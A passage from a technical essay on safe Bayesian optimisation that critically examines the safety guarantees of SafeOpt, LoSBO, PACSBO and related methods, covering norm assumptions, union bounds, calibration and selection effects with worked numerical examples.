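In their first simulation, Lederer and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 and the grid spacing to $10^{-8}$, which gives a multiple of about 9.6. They describe the resulting safety bound as rather conservative and attribute this partly to the choice of 1%. But a failure probability of 10% would only have reduced the multiple to 9.4, because most of it comes from the very large number of grid points. They also estimated the limit on the slope from the prior, with another 1% chance of error, so the combined guarantee is 98%.

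Fiedler and colleagues reject this approach for SafeOpt because the function there is fixed. One of their simulations shows that the average failure rate over functions can be far below the rate for a particular function, although it tested a rule of thumb and not the bound of Lederer and colleagues. They generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each, and checked whether a band of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, the band failed for 27% of the data sets, but the standard deviation of the failure rate across functions was 39 percentage points, so at least one function must have had a failure rate above 80%.

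The Bayesian average may be useful to a manufacturer who has records of many earlier patients and a prior that matches them, because it predicts how often the device will fail across that population. A single patient needs the frequentist guarantee, or a reason to believe they are typical.

### Two probabilities in one statement

Some theorems contain two probabilities. For example, in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) prove that in each iteration, with confidence at least $1-\kappa$, the next setting is safe with probability at least $1-\nu$.

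Their algorithm calculates its bounds from random functions generated to fit the data. The lower bound at each setting is the lowest value among these functions. The confidence $1-\kappa$ refers to the random draws of these functions, which could all happen to be too high. The probability $1-\nu$ refers to the true function, which the theorem treats as one more draw from the same distribution.

Suppose the computer computes a lower bound at one setting by drawing $m$ values and taking the lowest. The bound is too high for $\nu = 0.1$ only if every draw misses the lowest 10% of the distribution. The probability of this is $0.9^m$, which is just under 0.1% for 66 draws. So with confidence 99.9%, the true value has at most a 10% chance of lying below the bound. Tokmak and colleagues need many more draws because their bounds have to hold at every setting at once.

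They used the same values, $\kappa = 0.001$ and $\nu = 0.1$, to tune a real pendulum over 20 iterations and observed no violations. The theorem did not predict this result. It allows a risk of about 10% in each iteration, so the union bound over 20 iterations exceeds 100%. If the iterations were independent and each had exactly a 10% risk, the probability of a run without violations would be about 12%.

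To limit the sum of these risks to 10% over the whole run, $\nu$ would have to be 0.005. In the example with one setting, the computer would then need 1,379 draws instead of 66. The chance of bad draws also adds up, reaching 2% over 20 iterations.

### The risk of the next trial

Suppose the patient has completed several steps and the clinician is about to raise the current again. A $\delta$ of 0.01 means that the risk of the whole run, calculated before the first score, is at most 1%. It does not mean that the next step has a 1% risk, because $\delta$ is not updated when data arrive.

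Sometimes the data show that the bounds have failed. Suppose the band for 1.5 mA runs from 1 to 3 points after two trials and from −1 to 0.5 points after five. The two bands do not overlap, so they cannot both contain the true value. Given these data, the probability that all the bounds are right is zero, although $\delta$ is still 0.01.

In the frequentist setting, the curve is fixed and the scores are already known, so the next current is either safe or unsafe, and there is no probability left to calculate. A Bayesian model does give a risk for the next trial. For the patient who gave a score of 3 at 1 mA, the probability that the true margin is negative is about 0.8% at 1.5 mA and about 15% at 2.0 mA. These probabilities are conditional on the data, so they remain valid even if the algorithm used the same data to choose the current. The problem with the 20 unsafe patterns therefore does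 not arise for a single step in a Bayesian model.

But all of these probabilities are conditional on the model being right. Tokmak and colleagues stress that their distribution of functions is a modelling assumption and that the guarantee depends on it. SafeOpt's guarantee likewise depends on its assumptions about the starting set and the function norm.

Let $q$ be the probability that some assumption is false. The theorem places no limit on the risk in that case, so the total risk could be as high as

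$$(1-q)\,\delta + q$$

If an engineer is 95% sure of the assumptions and sets $\delta$ to 0.01, the chance that the safety guarantee fails is at most about 6%. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 lowers this limit only to about 5.1%, so the engineer would gain more by checking the assumptions. The true risk may be much lower, since $\delta$ is an upper limit and the bounds behind it are often cautious.

### A thousand patients

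If 1,000 patients each go through a run with $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem allows up to 10 failed runs on average. A failed run contains at least one violation, which could range from brief discomfort to an injury.

If the risk is exactly 1% for each patient and the runs are independent, the number of failed runs will usually be between 4 and 17, and the chance that nobody has a violation is less than one in 20,000. To be 99% sure of no violation in the whole group, a manufacturer needs a failure probability of 0.00001 per patient.

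According to the formula for $\beta$, this has a fairly small effect. In the earlier example with a norm limit of 2, the scaling factor rises from 5.72 to 7.26, and the highest certified current after the first trial falls from 1.24 mA to 1.18 mA. The assumptions are much harder to justify to that standard, since no engineer can be 99.999% sure of a norm limit for the human spinal cord.

The average number of failures is at most 10 whether or not the runs are independent, but the spread around that average depends on independence. All the devices may use the same kernel, norm limit and software, so an error in any of them affects every patient. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the manufacturer has chosen too long a length-scale, and that 30% of runs fail if it has. Then there is a 95% chance that about 10 runs or fewer will fail, and a 5% chance that about 300 will.

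The manufacturer can watch for this. If the guarantee held and the patients were independent, the probability of three or more failed runs among the first 20 patients would be only about 0.1%. A third failure among them would be a good reason to stop and check the model, although by then three patients would already have had a violation.

### Checking a recent theorem

In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) study systems for which an engineer knows only a linear approximation. They use a Gaussian process to learn the remainder $r(x)$, the part of the dynamics that the approximation misses. Their main example is a simulation of three connected tanks whose water levels must stay between two limits.

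The error bound and the safety claim are, in slightly simplified notation,

$$P\big[\,\lVert r(x)-\mu_t(x)\rVert \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for all } x$$

$$P\big[\,\text{states and inputs stay within their limits for all } k \ge 0\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The bound is pointwise because "for all $x$" is outside the probability. The claim covers an infinite run, so the proof has to extend the bound to all states the system visits and to all time steps.

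The gap over states is easy to close. Tonini and colleagues' formula for $\beta_t$ has the same form as a well-known bound that, according to Fiedler and colleagues, holds for all inputs and times at once. Tonini and colleagues could therefore have moved "for all $x$" inside the probability if they had also accepted that bound's assumptions about the function norm and the noise.

The gap over time is more serious. The proof uses a function $V$ that is zero at the desired operating point and grows with distance from it. At each step, the controller looks for an input that reduces $V$ for every remainder within the error bounds. The first part of the theorem assumes that the bounds hold for the model at one time, with probability $1-\delta_t$, and concludes that the system stays within its limits at all later times. This conclusion could hold if the controller kept the same model, but the algorithm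 updates its model after every step, and each new model has new bounds that could fail.

The second part of the theorem assigns a failure probability $\delta_k$ to each step and combines the steps with the union bound. This is valid, but it covers only a run of fixed length $T$. For an infinite run, the designer could choose failure probabilities with a finite sum, such as $\delta_k = 6\delta/(\pi^2 k^2)$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, which add up to $\delta$. The bound that holds for all times at once would also work.

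Neither repair is quite enough, because a falling $V$ does not by itself keep the system within its limits. Suppose both coordinates of the state must lie between −1 and 1, and $V$ is the sum of their squares. A move from (0.9, 0.9) to (1.1, 0.5) reduces $V$ from 1.62 to 1.46 but makes the first coordinate too large. The proof would have to restrict the starting states to a region where this cannot happen, which the printed sketch does not do.

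Tonini and colleagues list as a limitation that their guarantees are "stepwise" and do not account for the risk that accumulates over a trajectory. This is hard to reconcile with their claim about all time, but the stepwise reading is safer. The constraint in their appendix also applies per step, requiring the water levels to be within their limits with probability $1-\delta$ at each time $k$.

The numbers for the water tanks also fit this reading. The initial certificate uses a risk level of 0.06 and a scaling factor of 2.797, which equals $\sqrt{2\ln(3/0.06)}$. This factor would cover three Gaussian errors, one for each tank, at a single state and a single time. The simulation ran for about 2,000 one-second steps without a violation, whereas a risk of 6% per step would have permitted 120 violations on average. Limiting the risk of the whole run to 6% with a union bound requires a risk of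 0.003% per step, for which the same formula gives a scaling factor of 4.8.

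## The assumption about the unknown function

SafeOpt's proof depends on uniform coverage, which depends on two assumptions about the constraint function $g$. The function must belong to the function space of the chosen kernel, and its norm in that space must be at most $B$, a number the user supplies. The scaling factor $\beta$ increases with $B$, so if $B$ is too small, the confidence bands may be too narrow.

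### What the norm measures

A kernel generates its function space by adding up bumps. Each bump is a copy of the kernel with its centre at some input $c_i$, multiplied by a height $a_i$. A function built in this way, and its norm, are

$$g(x) = \sum_i a_i\,k(x,c_i) \qquad\qquad \lVert g\rVert^2 = \sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(c_i,c_j)$$

The reproducing kernel Hilbert space consists of all weighted sums of kernel functions centered at different points, together with the limits of those sums. For a squared exponential kernel with a variance of 1, each kernel function is a bump of height 1 and has a norm of 1. Scaling the bump to height 3 raises the norm to 3, while adding a second bump of height 1 far from the first raises it to about $\sqrt{2}$. The norm therefore grows with both the height and the number of separate bumps.

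It also grows with fine detail. Fiedler and colleagues describe the norm as a generalised energy that penalises rapid variation. We can see how severe the penalty is by returning to the patient with the stimulator, whose kernel had a length-scale of 1 mA. Suppose the margin of tolerance has a single bump, one point high, with width $w$:

$$g(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

The bump's norm is $w/(2w^2-1)^{1/4}$ when $2w^2 > 1$. Narrower bumps have infinite norm, so they do not belong to the space.

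| Width of the bump | Steepest slope (points per mA) | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 mA | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 mA | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| 0.72 mA | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| 0.71 mA | 0.85 | 2.36 |
| 0.70 mA | 0.87 | infinite |

The curves with widths of 0.72 and 0.70 mA never differ by more than about 0.02 points. The noise in the patient's scores was 0.1 points, so telling the curves apart would take very many trials. Yet a norm limit of 2 covers the wider curve, while no finite limit covers the narrower one.

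### A length-scale that is too long

The proof requires the true function to be a member of the function space. Researchers often treat this as a mild assumption, and *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) calls it harmless in most cases. For many common kernels, members of the space can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. But a close approximation does not meet the proof's requirement, and its norm may be enormous.

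Fiedler and colleagues are more careful in their earlier, longer paper, where they warn that the unknown function can lie outside the kernel's space even when the user picks the right type of kernel, because the length-scale may be wrong. For squared exponential kernels, the space for a short length-scale contains the space for any longer one, but not the other way round. In the example, a bump 1 mA wide is not in the space if the clinician's length-scale exceeds 1.41 mA.

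SafeOpt already uses a finite list of candidate currents, but this does not solve the problem. Every function on a finite list has a finite norm, because there are only finitely many values to match. If the norm of the full curve is infinite, however, the norm on the list grows without limit as the list becomes finer.

A very short length-scale is safer but slows exploration. With a length-scale of 0.2 mA, the 1 mA bump has a norm of 1.89, so a limit of 2 still covers it. But after a first score of 1.5 at 1 mA, the highest certified current would be only 1.05 mA, compared with 1.24 mA for the original length-scale.

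Fiedler and colleagues tested wrong length-scales with Matérn kernels, whose functions can be rougher than those of the squared exponential kernel. When the model's length-scale was four times the true one, SafeOpt had violations even with the correct $B$ for the true kernel. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average. Both are far above the 1% the researchers had set.

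Changing the length-scale of a Matérn kernel changes the norms of the functions in its space, but not which functions belong to it. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel, which the paper uses in several tests, quadrupling the length-scale can multiply a function's norm by up to eight. A norm bound $B$ is therefore meaningful only for a particular kernel, and a user who changes the length-scale has to revise $B$ too.

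### Why B is so hard to know

An engineer usually knows something about the range of a quantity and how fast it can change. A limit on the norm implies limits on both, but the converse is false. In the earlier stimulation example, the 0.70 mA bump never exceeds 1 point and its slope stays below 0.9, but its norm is infinite.

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge of the function into an upper limit $B$, except in trivial cases. Some of these descriptions express the norm through the function's frequencies, and others through its exact values at many inputs. Many other kernel methods avoid this difficulty because they never use $B$, and their theory only requires the norm to be finite. SafeOpt, however, needs a value for $B$ in its formula before the first trial.

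Measurements do not supply the missing value either, because they give only a lower bound on the function's norm. Many functions pass through the same data points, and the smoothest has the smallest norm. The true function could dip sharply between two points and have a much larger norm.

### Simulations in which the norm is known

To find out how much a wrong value matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions, each with a norm of exactly 10. They used a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of about 0.14 on the interval from −2 to 2, so the functions had many bumps.

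In the first test, described earlier, a band with $\beta = 2$ missed part of the function for an average of 2,727 of 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the maximum possible with this average, about 4,450. So for many functions, the band must have missed part of the function for either almost all data sets or almost none.

According to the paper, all measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole interval from −2 to 2, so some failures may have occurred where the model had no data. These failures need not lead to violations, because the lower bound there is about −2, which is usually too low to certify anything.

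In a second test, the researchers ran SafeOpt itself with the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value, which made a substantial part of the interval unsafe. They gave the algorithm a correct Lipschitz constant, 10% above the steepest slope they had measured on a fine grid. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with $\beta = 2$ contained a violation.

With the rigorous formula, $\delta = 0.01$ and the correct norm of 10, the same function produced no violations in 10,000 runs. When the researchers entered a norm of 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs contained a violation.

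The paper's text presents this as a single generated function, but its summary of all 100 functions lists identical rates for the worst one. The summary also includes LoSBO, an alternative algorithm described below. Performance is how far the final recommendation lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
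|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The guarantee applies to every function separately, so a low average violation rate does not show that it held. With the norm set to 2.5, the average rate was below 1%, but the rate for the worst function was more than 13 times the permitted rate.

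The worst case is a single function, but it is enough to disprove the claim that a factor of 2 limits the risk to 1% for all functions when the kernel, the noise level and the Lipschitz constant are correct. It does not show how often a robot would violate its constraints with the same factor. The researchers chose the norm of 10 themselves, and a factor of 2 might have been adequate with a correct kernel and a much smaller norm.

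Zero violations also do not necessarily mean that the algorithm explored safely. Ten thousand runs without a violation on one function mean that the true violation rate for that function is very likely below 0.03%. But across all functions, 30% of the runs with the correct norm never left the starting set, where they could not violate the safety constraint.

### Fixed factors in practice

Most practitioners have avoided specifying $B$ by setting $\beta$ to a constant. Fiedler and colleagues list earlier work with factors of 2, 3 and 4, and they know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a rigorous bound. They accept that a constant can be a useful heuristic. For example, the quadrotor flew with a factor of 2, and the robot arm avoided the wall with a factor of 3.

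These results are evidence about those machines. A controller tuned by an expert may start well inside the safe region, and its constraint values may change gradually around that starting point. If a failed trial wastes only an afternoon, a method that is usually safe may be enough. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that algorithms of this kind are "cautious" in practice but do not guarantee a hard safety limit.

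The old habits persist in recent work. The water-tank simulation by Tonini and colleagues (2026) started from a factor that contains no function norm. *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, also from 2026, assumes a known norm limit for the danger level of unfamiliar terrain and unknown household objects. It uses the limit as a Lipschitz constant too, with a distance calculated from the kernel:

$$|q(x)-q(z)| \le L\sqrt{k(x,x)-2k(x,z)+k(z,z)}$$

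Here $q$ is the danger level and $L$ is the norm limit. If $L$ is too small, this inequality can also fail, so the algorithm can lose two safeguards at once.

An engineer who tunes $\beta$ by experiment, starting with 2 and increasing it after every failure, learns that it is too small only through the violations that the safe set is meant to prevent. To tune $\beta$ in a simulator instead, the engineer would have to assume that the simulator is accurate near the dangerous settings.

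A very large $B$ does not work either, because it shrinks the safe set. In the stimulation example, a limit of 2 certifies currents up to 1.24 mA after the first trial, a limit of 4 up to 1.16 mA, and a limit of 10 up to 1.04 mA. Above about 11, even the lower bound at 1 mA falls below zero, although the patient has just tried that current and given a good score. In the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, setting the limit to twice the correct norm more than doubled the share of runs that never started. Without a practical way to estimate the norm, a user cannot tell whether a limit of 20 is higher than necessary or still too low.

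### Replacing the norm with a limit on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It needs a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the constraint function and a limit $E$ on the size of the measurement noise. After a trial at $x_t$ with the reading $y_t$, it adds every setting $x$ that satisfies

$$y_t - E - L\,|x-x_t| \ge 0$$

The proof is short. The reading is $y_t = g(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is never larger than $E$. For any newly added setting,

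$$g(x) \ge g(x_t) - L\,|x-x_t| = y_t - \varepsilon_t - L\,|x-x_t| \ge y_t - E - L\,|x-x_t| \ge 0$$

The settings in the starting set are safe by assumption, so every later setting is safe too. This result is deterministic, so LoSBO never causes a violation if the two limits are correct.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified setting to try next, but no longer uses it to determine which settings are safe. The user can therefore change the kernel or $\beta$ during a run without affecting safety. In the simulations, LoSBO with $\beta = 2$ had no violations and performed better than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

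In the stimulation example, suppose that the margin changes by at most 2 points per milliampere and that each score is within 0.3 points of the truth. After a score of 1.5 at 1 mA, LoSBO certifies currents up to 1.6 mA, since $(1.5-0.3)/2 = 0.6$. If the margin could actually change by 4 points per milliampere, it might be as low as −1.2 points at 1.6 mA.

The noise limit is also a strong assumption. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, about one score in 740 would be more than 0.3 points too high. Repeating a measurement helps less than it does in SafeOpt, because LoSBO subtracts the full $E$ from every reading instead of averaging the noise away.

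A setting just above the threshold is safe, but a noisy reading there may fall below zero and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting $E$ to twice the noise limit, as they did in their simulations. Every newly certified setting then has a true value at least one noise limit above the threshold, so its reading cannot fall below zero.

Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO eventually explores everything within reach, and they suspect that it fails to do so for some unusual functions. We also learn little from their simulations about how to find $L$, because they computed it from the function that the algorithm was supposed to discover. They suggest that engineers could derive it from physics or detailed simulations.

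Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that both limits are usually unknown and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. This is a fair point about estimation from data, but a slope is much easier to judge than a norm. An engineer may know how much a motor's speed changes per volt without knowing anything about the function's norm. For the kernel in the example, a norm limit also implies a slope limit, so anyone who could justify the first could justify the second.

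### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, kept the norm but replaced the user's guess with an estimate. They trained a neural network to predict the unknown function's norm from the norm of the Gaussian process mean and the density of the measurements. Because the norm of the mean tends to be too low, the algorithm also generates random functions that fit the data and checks that its estimate is at least their average norm plus a margin for the limited number of functions. If the check keeps failing, the algorithm multiplies the estimate by a safety factor that the user chooses.

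In an example with a true norm of 1, this check required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the estimate starts out cautious and improves with more data. In another simulation, with a true norm of 2, SafeOpt with a fixed limit of 0.4 tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO stayed safe even though it also started from overly optimistic settings.

The method assumes that the unknown function's norm is no larger than the average norm of all the random functions the algorithm could generate. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, especially when the norm is very large and there are few measurements. Their theorem covers only the estimate of the norm and does not prove that the search is safe.

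The 2025 paper adds a safety proof and uses a different rule:

1. After each trial, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data to within the noise.
2. It calculates the norm of each function and sorts the results.
3. It discards the largest norms, just under 80 of them with the paper's settings, and uses the largest remaining one as $B$.
4. It keeps the estimate from the previous round if that was smaller.

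A neural network can raise the estimate in step 3 as a precaution, but the proof does not depend on it. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.99$, or 89.1%. An estimate that is too low stays in use for the rest of the run because of step 4.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, and it was too low for only two of them. But the test functions were generated in much the same way as the algorithm's own random functions, so the test shows that the method works when its central assumption is roughly true.

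The paper assumes that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. As it concedes, nobody has access to the distribution that the true function came from, and the approach is essentially Bayesian. The user still has to choose the kernel and the range of the random bump heights, and these choices replace $B$.

The 2025 algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the data. A function may be smooth where the controller has been and very rough elsewhere, so one norm for the whole range can be needlessly large. In the paper's example, a controller setting $a$ multiplies a deviation at every step. A deviation that starts at 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps if $a$ is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if $a$ is 1.0001.

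This example supports using local norms, but it also shows a weakness in any estimate based on safe data. All the safe measurements come from the side where the system behaves well, so they may show little of the steep change at the boundary, where SafeOpt often explores.

In simulated control tasks, the 2025 algorithm had no violations, whereas SafeOpt with a norm that was too small had frequent ones, including crashes of a simulated lunar lander. Both papers also test their algorithms on a real Furuta pendulum, where the controller has to balance a rod upright on a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally. PACSBO tuned two of the controller's parameters with 15 samples, and the 2025 algorithm tuned them with 30 iterations. Neither had a failure.

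### Sampling whole functions

In their 2026 paper, Tokmak and colleagues dispense with the norm. They write the unknown function as a weighted sum of fixed shapes, with random weights. The user chooses the shapes and the distribution of the weights. The algorithm draws a set of weights and a set of possible noise values, then changes the weights as little as possible so that the function fits the data once that noise is removed. It repeats this many times, and the extremes of the sampled functions form the confidence band.

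This approach can represent functions that jump, which a squared exponential kernel cannot. A designer who expects an abrupt failure, such as the drop in performance when the quadrotor crashed, could include step-shaped functions in the model.

Making the band reliable enough can require many sampled functions. For 1,000 candidate settings, a general formula required 21,338. A refined method needs fewer because it uses the fact that only a few sampled functions touch the edge of the band. In the same example, it needed 674 functions for the final band and 1,877 in total, and the band was narrower over most of the range.

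The 20-trial pendulum experiment described earlier had 10,201 candidate settings for two controller parameters. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. Starting from one safe setting, the algorithm kept both within their limits throughout, and the final controller made the rod swing much less.

The experiment shows that the method can work on a real machine, but it is weaker evidence that the assumed distribution was right. A wrong distribution could also have produced 20 safe trials if the pendulum tolerated errors in the model. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

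The three pendulum experiments also show how much freedom the user has in choosing the length-scale. All three tune the same two controller entries, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and use a Matérn-3/2 kernel. The length-scale is 0.1 in the 2024 paper, 0.2 in the 2025 paper and 0.01 in the 2026 paper. The 2026 value is not strictly comparable with the others because the kernel there only supplies the basic shapes. Still, a twentyfold range across such similar experiments suggests that an engineer cannot simply look up the length-scale.

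### What safe trials cannot reveal

All of these methods still need an assumption that cannot be checked safely with data. Suppose two patients have identical margins of tolerance up to 1.5 mA. Beyond that point, the first patient's margin declines slowly, while the second patient's drops below zero at 1.6 mA. If the clinician stays at or below 1.5 mA, both patients will give the same scores, apart from noise. No algorithm can use these scores to distinguish the two patients, so any algorithm that certifies 1.6 mA for the first will also certify it for the second.

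An algorithm has to rule out the second curve before it can certify an untried current as safe. SafeOpt rules it out with a limit on the function's norm, and LoSBO with a limit on its slope. The methods that sample random functions make such a curve improbable.

Data from safe settings can expose a false assumption. LoSBO assumes a Lipschitz bound $L$ on the unknown function and a bound $E$ on the measurement noise. If readings at $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than $L\,|x_1-x_2| + 2E$, at least one of these bounds is wrong. But readings consistent with the bounds support them only in the region the controller has already explored. Evidence about other settings has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics of the machine or records of similar machines that have failed.

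## Calibration, and why a calibrated model can still certify unsafe choices

An engineer who cannot justify a norm limit can still test the model's predictions against new measurements. The usual test is for calibration, which means that stated confidence matches observed frequency. For example, a calibrated model's 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes. This test is useful, but a model can pass it and still certify unsafe settings.

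### Measuring and correcting calibration

Weather forecasters have studied calibration for a long time. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, gave a simple way to measure and correct it for any model that predicts a number with some uncertainty. Let $q_t(p)$ be the value that, according to the model, outcome $y_t$ will stay below with probability $p$. The model is calibrated if, as the number of outcomes $T$ grows,

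$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes with } y_t \le q_t(p)}{T} \to p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

To check this, the user holds out some data from fitting. For each of several levels $p_j$, the user computes the share $\hat p_j$ of held-out outcomes that fall below the value predicted for that level. The sum of the squared gaps $(p_j - \hat p_j)^2$ is a calibration error, which is zero when every share matches its level.

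The correction relabels the model's confidence levels. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% value, that value becomes the 80% value. Doing this at every level gives a curve that maps stated confidence to observed frequency. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend fitting the curve on a separate data set and testing the result on another.

They tested the method on eight public data sets with 194 to 8,192 examples each. For a neural network that estimates its uncertainty, the calibration error fell on all eight, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For a simpler linear model, it fell on six and rose slightly on two.

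Control researchers now use similar corrections. Tonini and colleagues widen the standard deviation of their Gaussian process until the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean covers at least 95% of a validation set. They never narrow it, and they recalculate the correction only between runs. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) describes a method that keeps the Gaussian process mean but replaces the bell curve around it with a distribution fitted to the model's past errors.

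"Well-calibrated" can be confusing because it also has a much stricter meaning in this field. *SOMBRL* (2025), a reinforcement learning paper, uses it to mean uniform coverage, which the SafeOpt proof needs. A test on held-out data cannot establish uniform coverage.

### What an average can hide

Suppose the clinician has a list of 1,000 currents, from 0.002 to 2 mA. The model's 95% intervals contain the patient's true margin of tolerance at the weakest 950 currents. At the other 50, all above 1.9 mA, the whole interval lies above the true margin.

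If currents are drawn at random from the list and tested, about 95% of the intervals will be right, so the model passes. Relabelling the confidence levels would change nothing, because the stated and observed frequencies already agree. But if stronger currents work better, the search will move towards the 50 currents where every interval is wrong. Uniform coverage fails for this patient even though the model is calibrated.

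Calibration does not require the model to distinguish weak currents from strong ones. If the model gave the same wide interval for every current, and 95% of all scores fell inside it, the intervals would be calibrated. So Kuleshov and colleagues also measure sharpness, or how narrow the predictions are. A sharper model is more useful, but its errors can still cluster in one region.

One remedy is to correct the uncertainty separately in different regions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) does this for robots, using images of the surroundings to adjust the uncertainty of a motion model. The paper reports safer and more efficient plans than with a single global correction. For a new patient, however, there may be nothing like the camera image to show which currents the model gets wrong.

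Measurement noise can also hide miscalibration, because held-out data contain noisy scores instead of true margins. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the model assigns its estimate of the true margin a standard deviation of 0.1 points when its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The model's 95% intervals for scores would contain about 91% of them, close to the stated level, even though its 95% intervals for the true margin would contain it only 49% of the time.

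### The selection effect

Suppose a clinician has 1,000 stimulation patterns to choose from. Of these, 900 are unsafe, with true margins just below zero, and 100 are safe. The model's lower bound on each pattern's margin has a 5% chance of being too high. An unsafe pattern enters the safe set when its bound is too high, and the safe patterns enter it half the time.

| | Number | Chance of certification | Expected number certified |
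|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe patterns | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Safe patterns | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 95 |

On average, 45 of the 95 certified patterns are unsafe, or 47%. Yet only about 50 of the 1,000 lower bounds are wrong, which is the 5% error rate expected of 95% bounds. Nearly all of these errors end up in the safe set because an unsafe pattern gets certified when its lower bound is wrong.

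The share of the safe set that is unsafe depends on how common unsafe patterns are. If 100 patterns were unsafe and 900 were safe, with the same error rates, the safe set would contain about 5 unsafe patterns and 450 safe ones, so the share would be only 1.1%.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for whole policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If we estimate the risk of every candidate policy and deploy the boldest one that looks safe, we are more likely to pick a policy whose estimated risk happens to be too low.

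A Bayesian model with the correct prior escapes this effect. If it knows that 90% of patterns are unsafe, it calculates the risk for a pattern that has passed the test as

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 47\%$$

This is the true share, so the pattern would not count as safe under the model without stronger evidence, such as further measurements of similar patterns. Choosing among the patterns afterwards does not change these risks, because they are already conditional on the data.

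With a wrong prior, the same formula gives the wrong risk:

| Share of unsafe patterns the model assumes | Risk it reports for a pattern that passed | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 47% | 47% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 47% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 47% |

A clinician who required a risk below 5% would reject the patterns under the correct prior but accept them under the last one. In a Gaussian process, the mean and the kernel have the same role as the assumed share. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, warn that such a model is generally wrong to some degree.

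### How exploration changes the data

A calibration test applies to data like those in the test. Suppose the clinician checks the model on 100 scores at currents between 0.5 and 1.5 mA. As SafeOpt explores the edge of its growing safe set, it chooses more and more trials at currents the test did not cover.

This shift is especially hard to handle because the data cause it. The algorithm moves to 1.7 mA if the score at 1.5 mA is good and stays away if it is bad. Statisticians call this feedback covariate shift. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, a language model proposed sequences of symbols, a stand-in for designing biological molecules, and learned from the results. With no limit on how far the model could move from its safe starting behaviour, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%.

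A designer can mark the region where the test applies. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which deals with control from camera images, fits an ellipsoid around most of the calibration data. A planner can use such a region to avoid unfamiliar states, but a learner that never leaves it stops exploring.

Another remedy is to reweight the old data. Suppose a clinic has records of 900 trials at 1 mA with no violations and 100 trials at 1.5 mA with 10 violations. A new policy would use each current half the time. To estimate its risk, we give each trial at 1.5 mA a weight of 5, because the new policy uses this current five times as often. The estimate is $10 \times 5 / 1{,}000 = 5\%$, compared with 1% for the old policy.

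Reweighting lets a learner use familiar settings more often, but it cannot certify a setting that nobody has tried, such as 2 mA, for which the clinic has no records.

### Refitting the kernel during a run

The earlier examples kept the kernel fixed. Fiedler and colleagues note that, in practice, Bayesian optimisation programs often choose the length-scale and similar parameters during the search. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the observed data most probable. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) examines the weaknesses of this method.

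A small calculation shows the danger. Take the patient who gave a score of 1.5 at both 1 and 1.2 mA, with a prior standard deviation of 1 point and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With $\rho$ as the kernel value between the two currents, the logarithm of the likelihood is, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{2.25}{1.01+\rho} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1.01^2-\rho^2\right)$$

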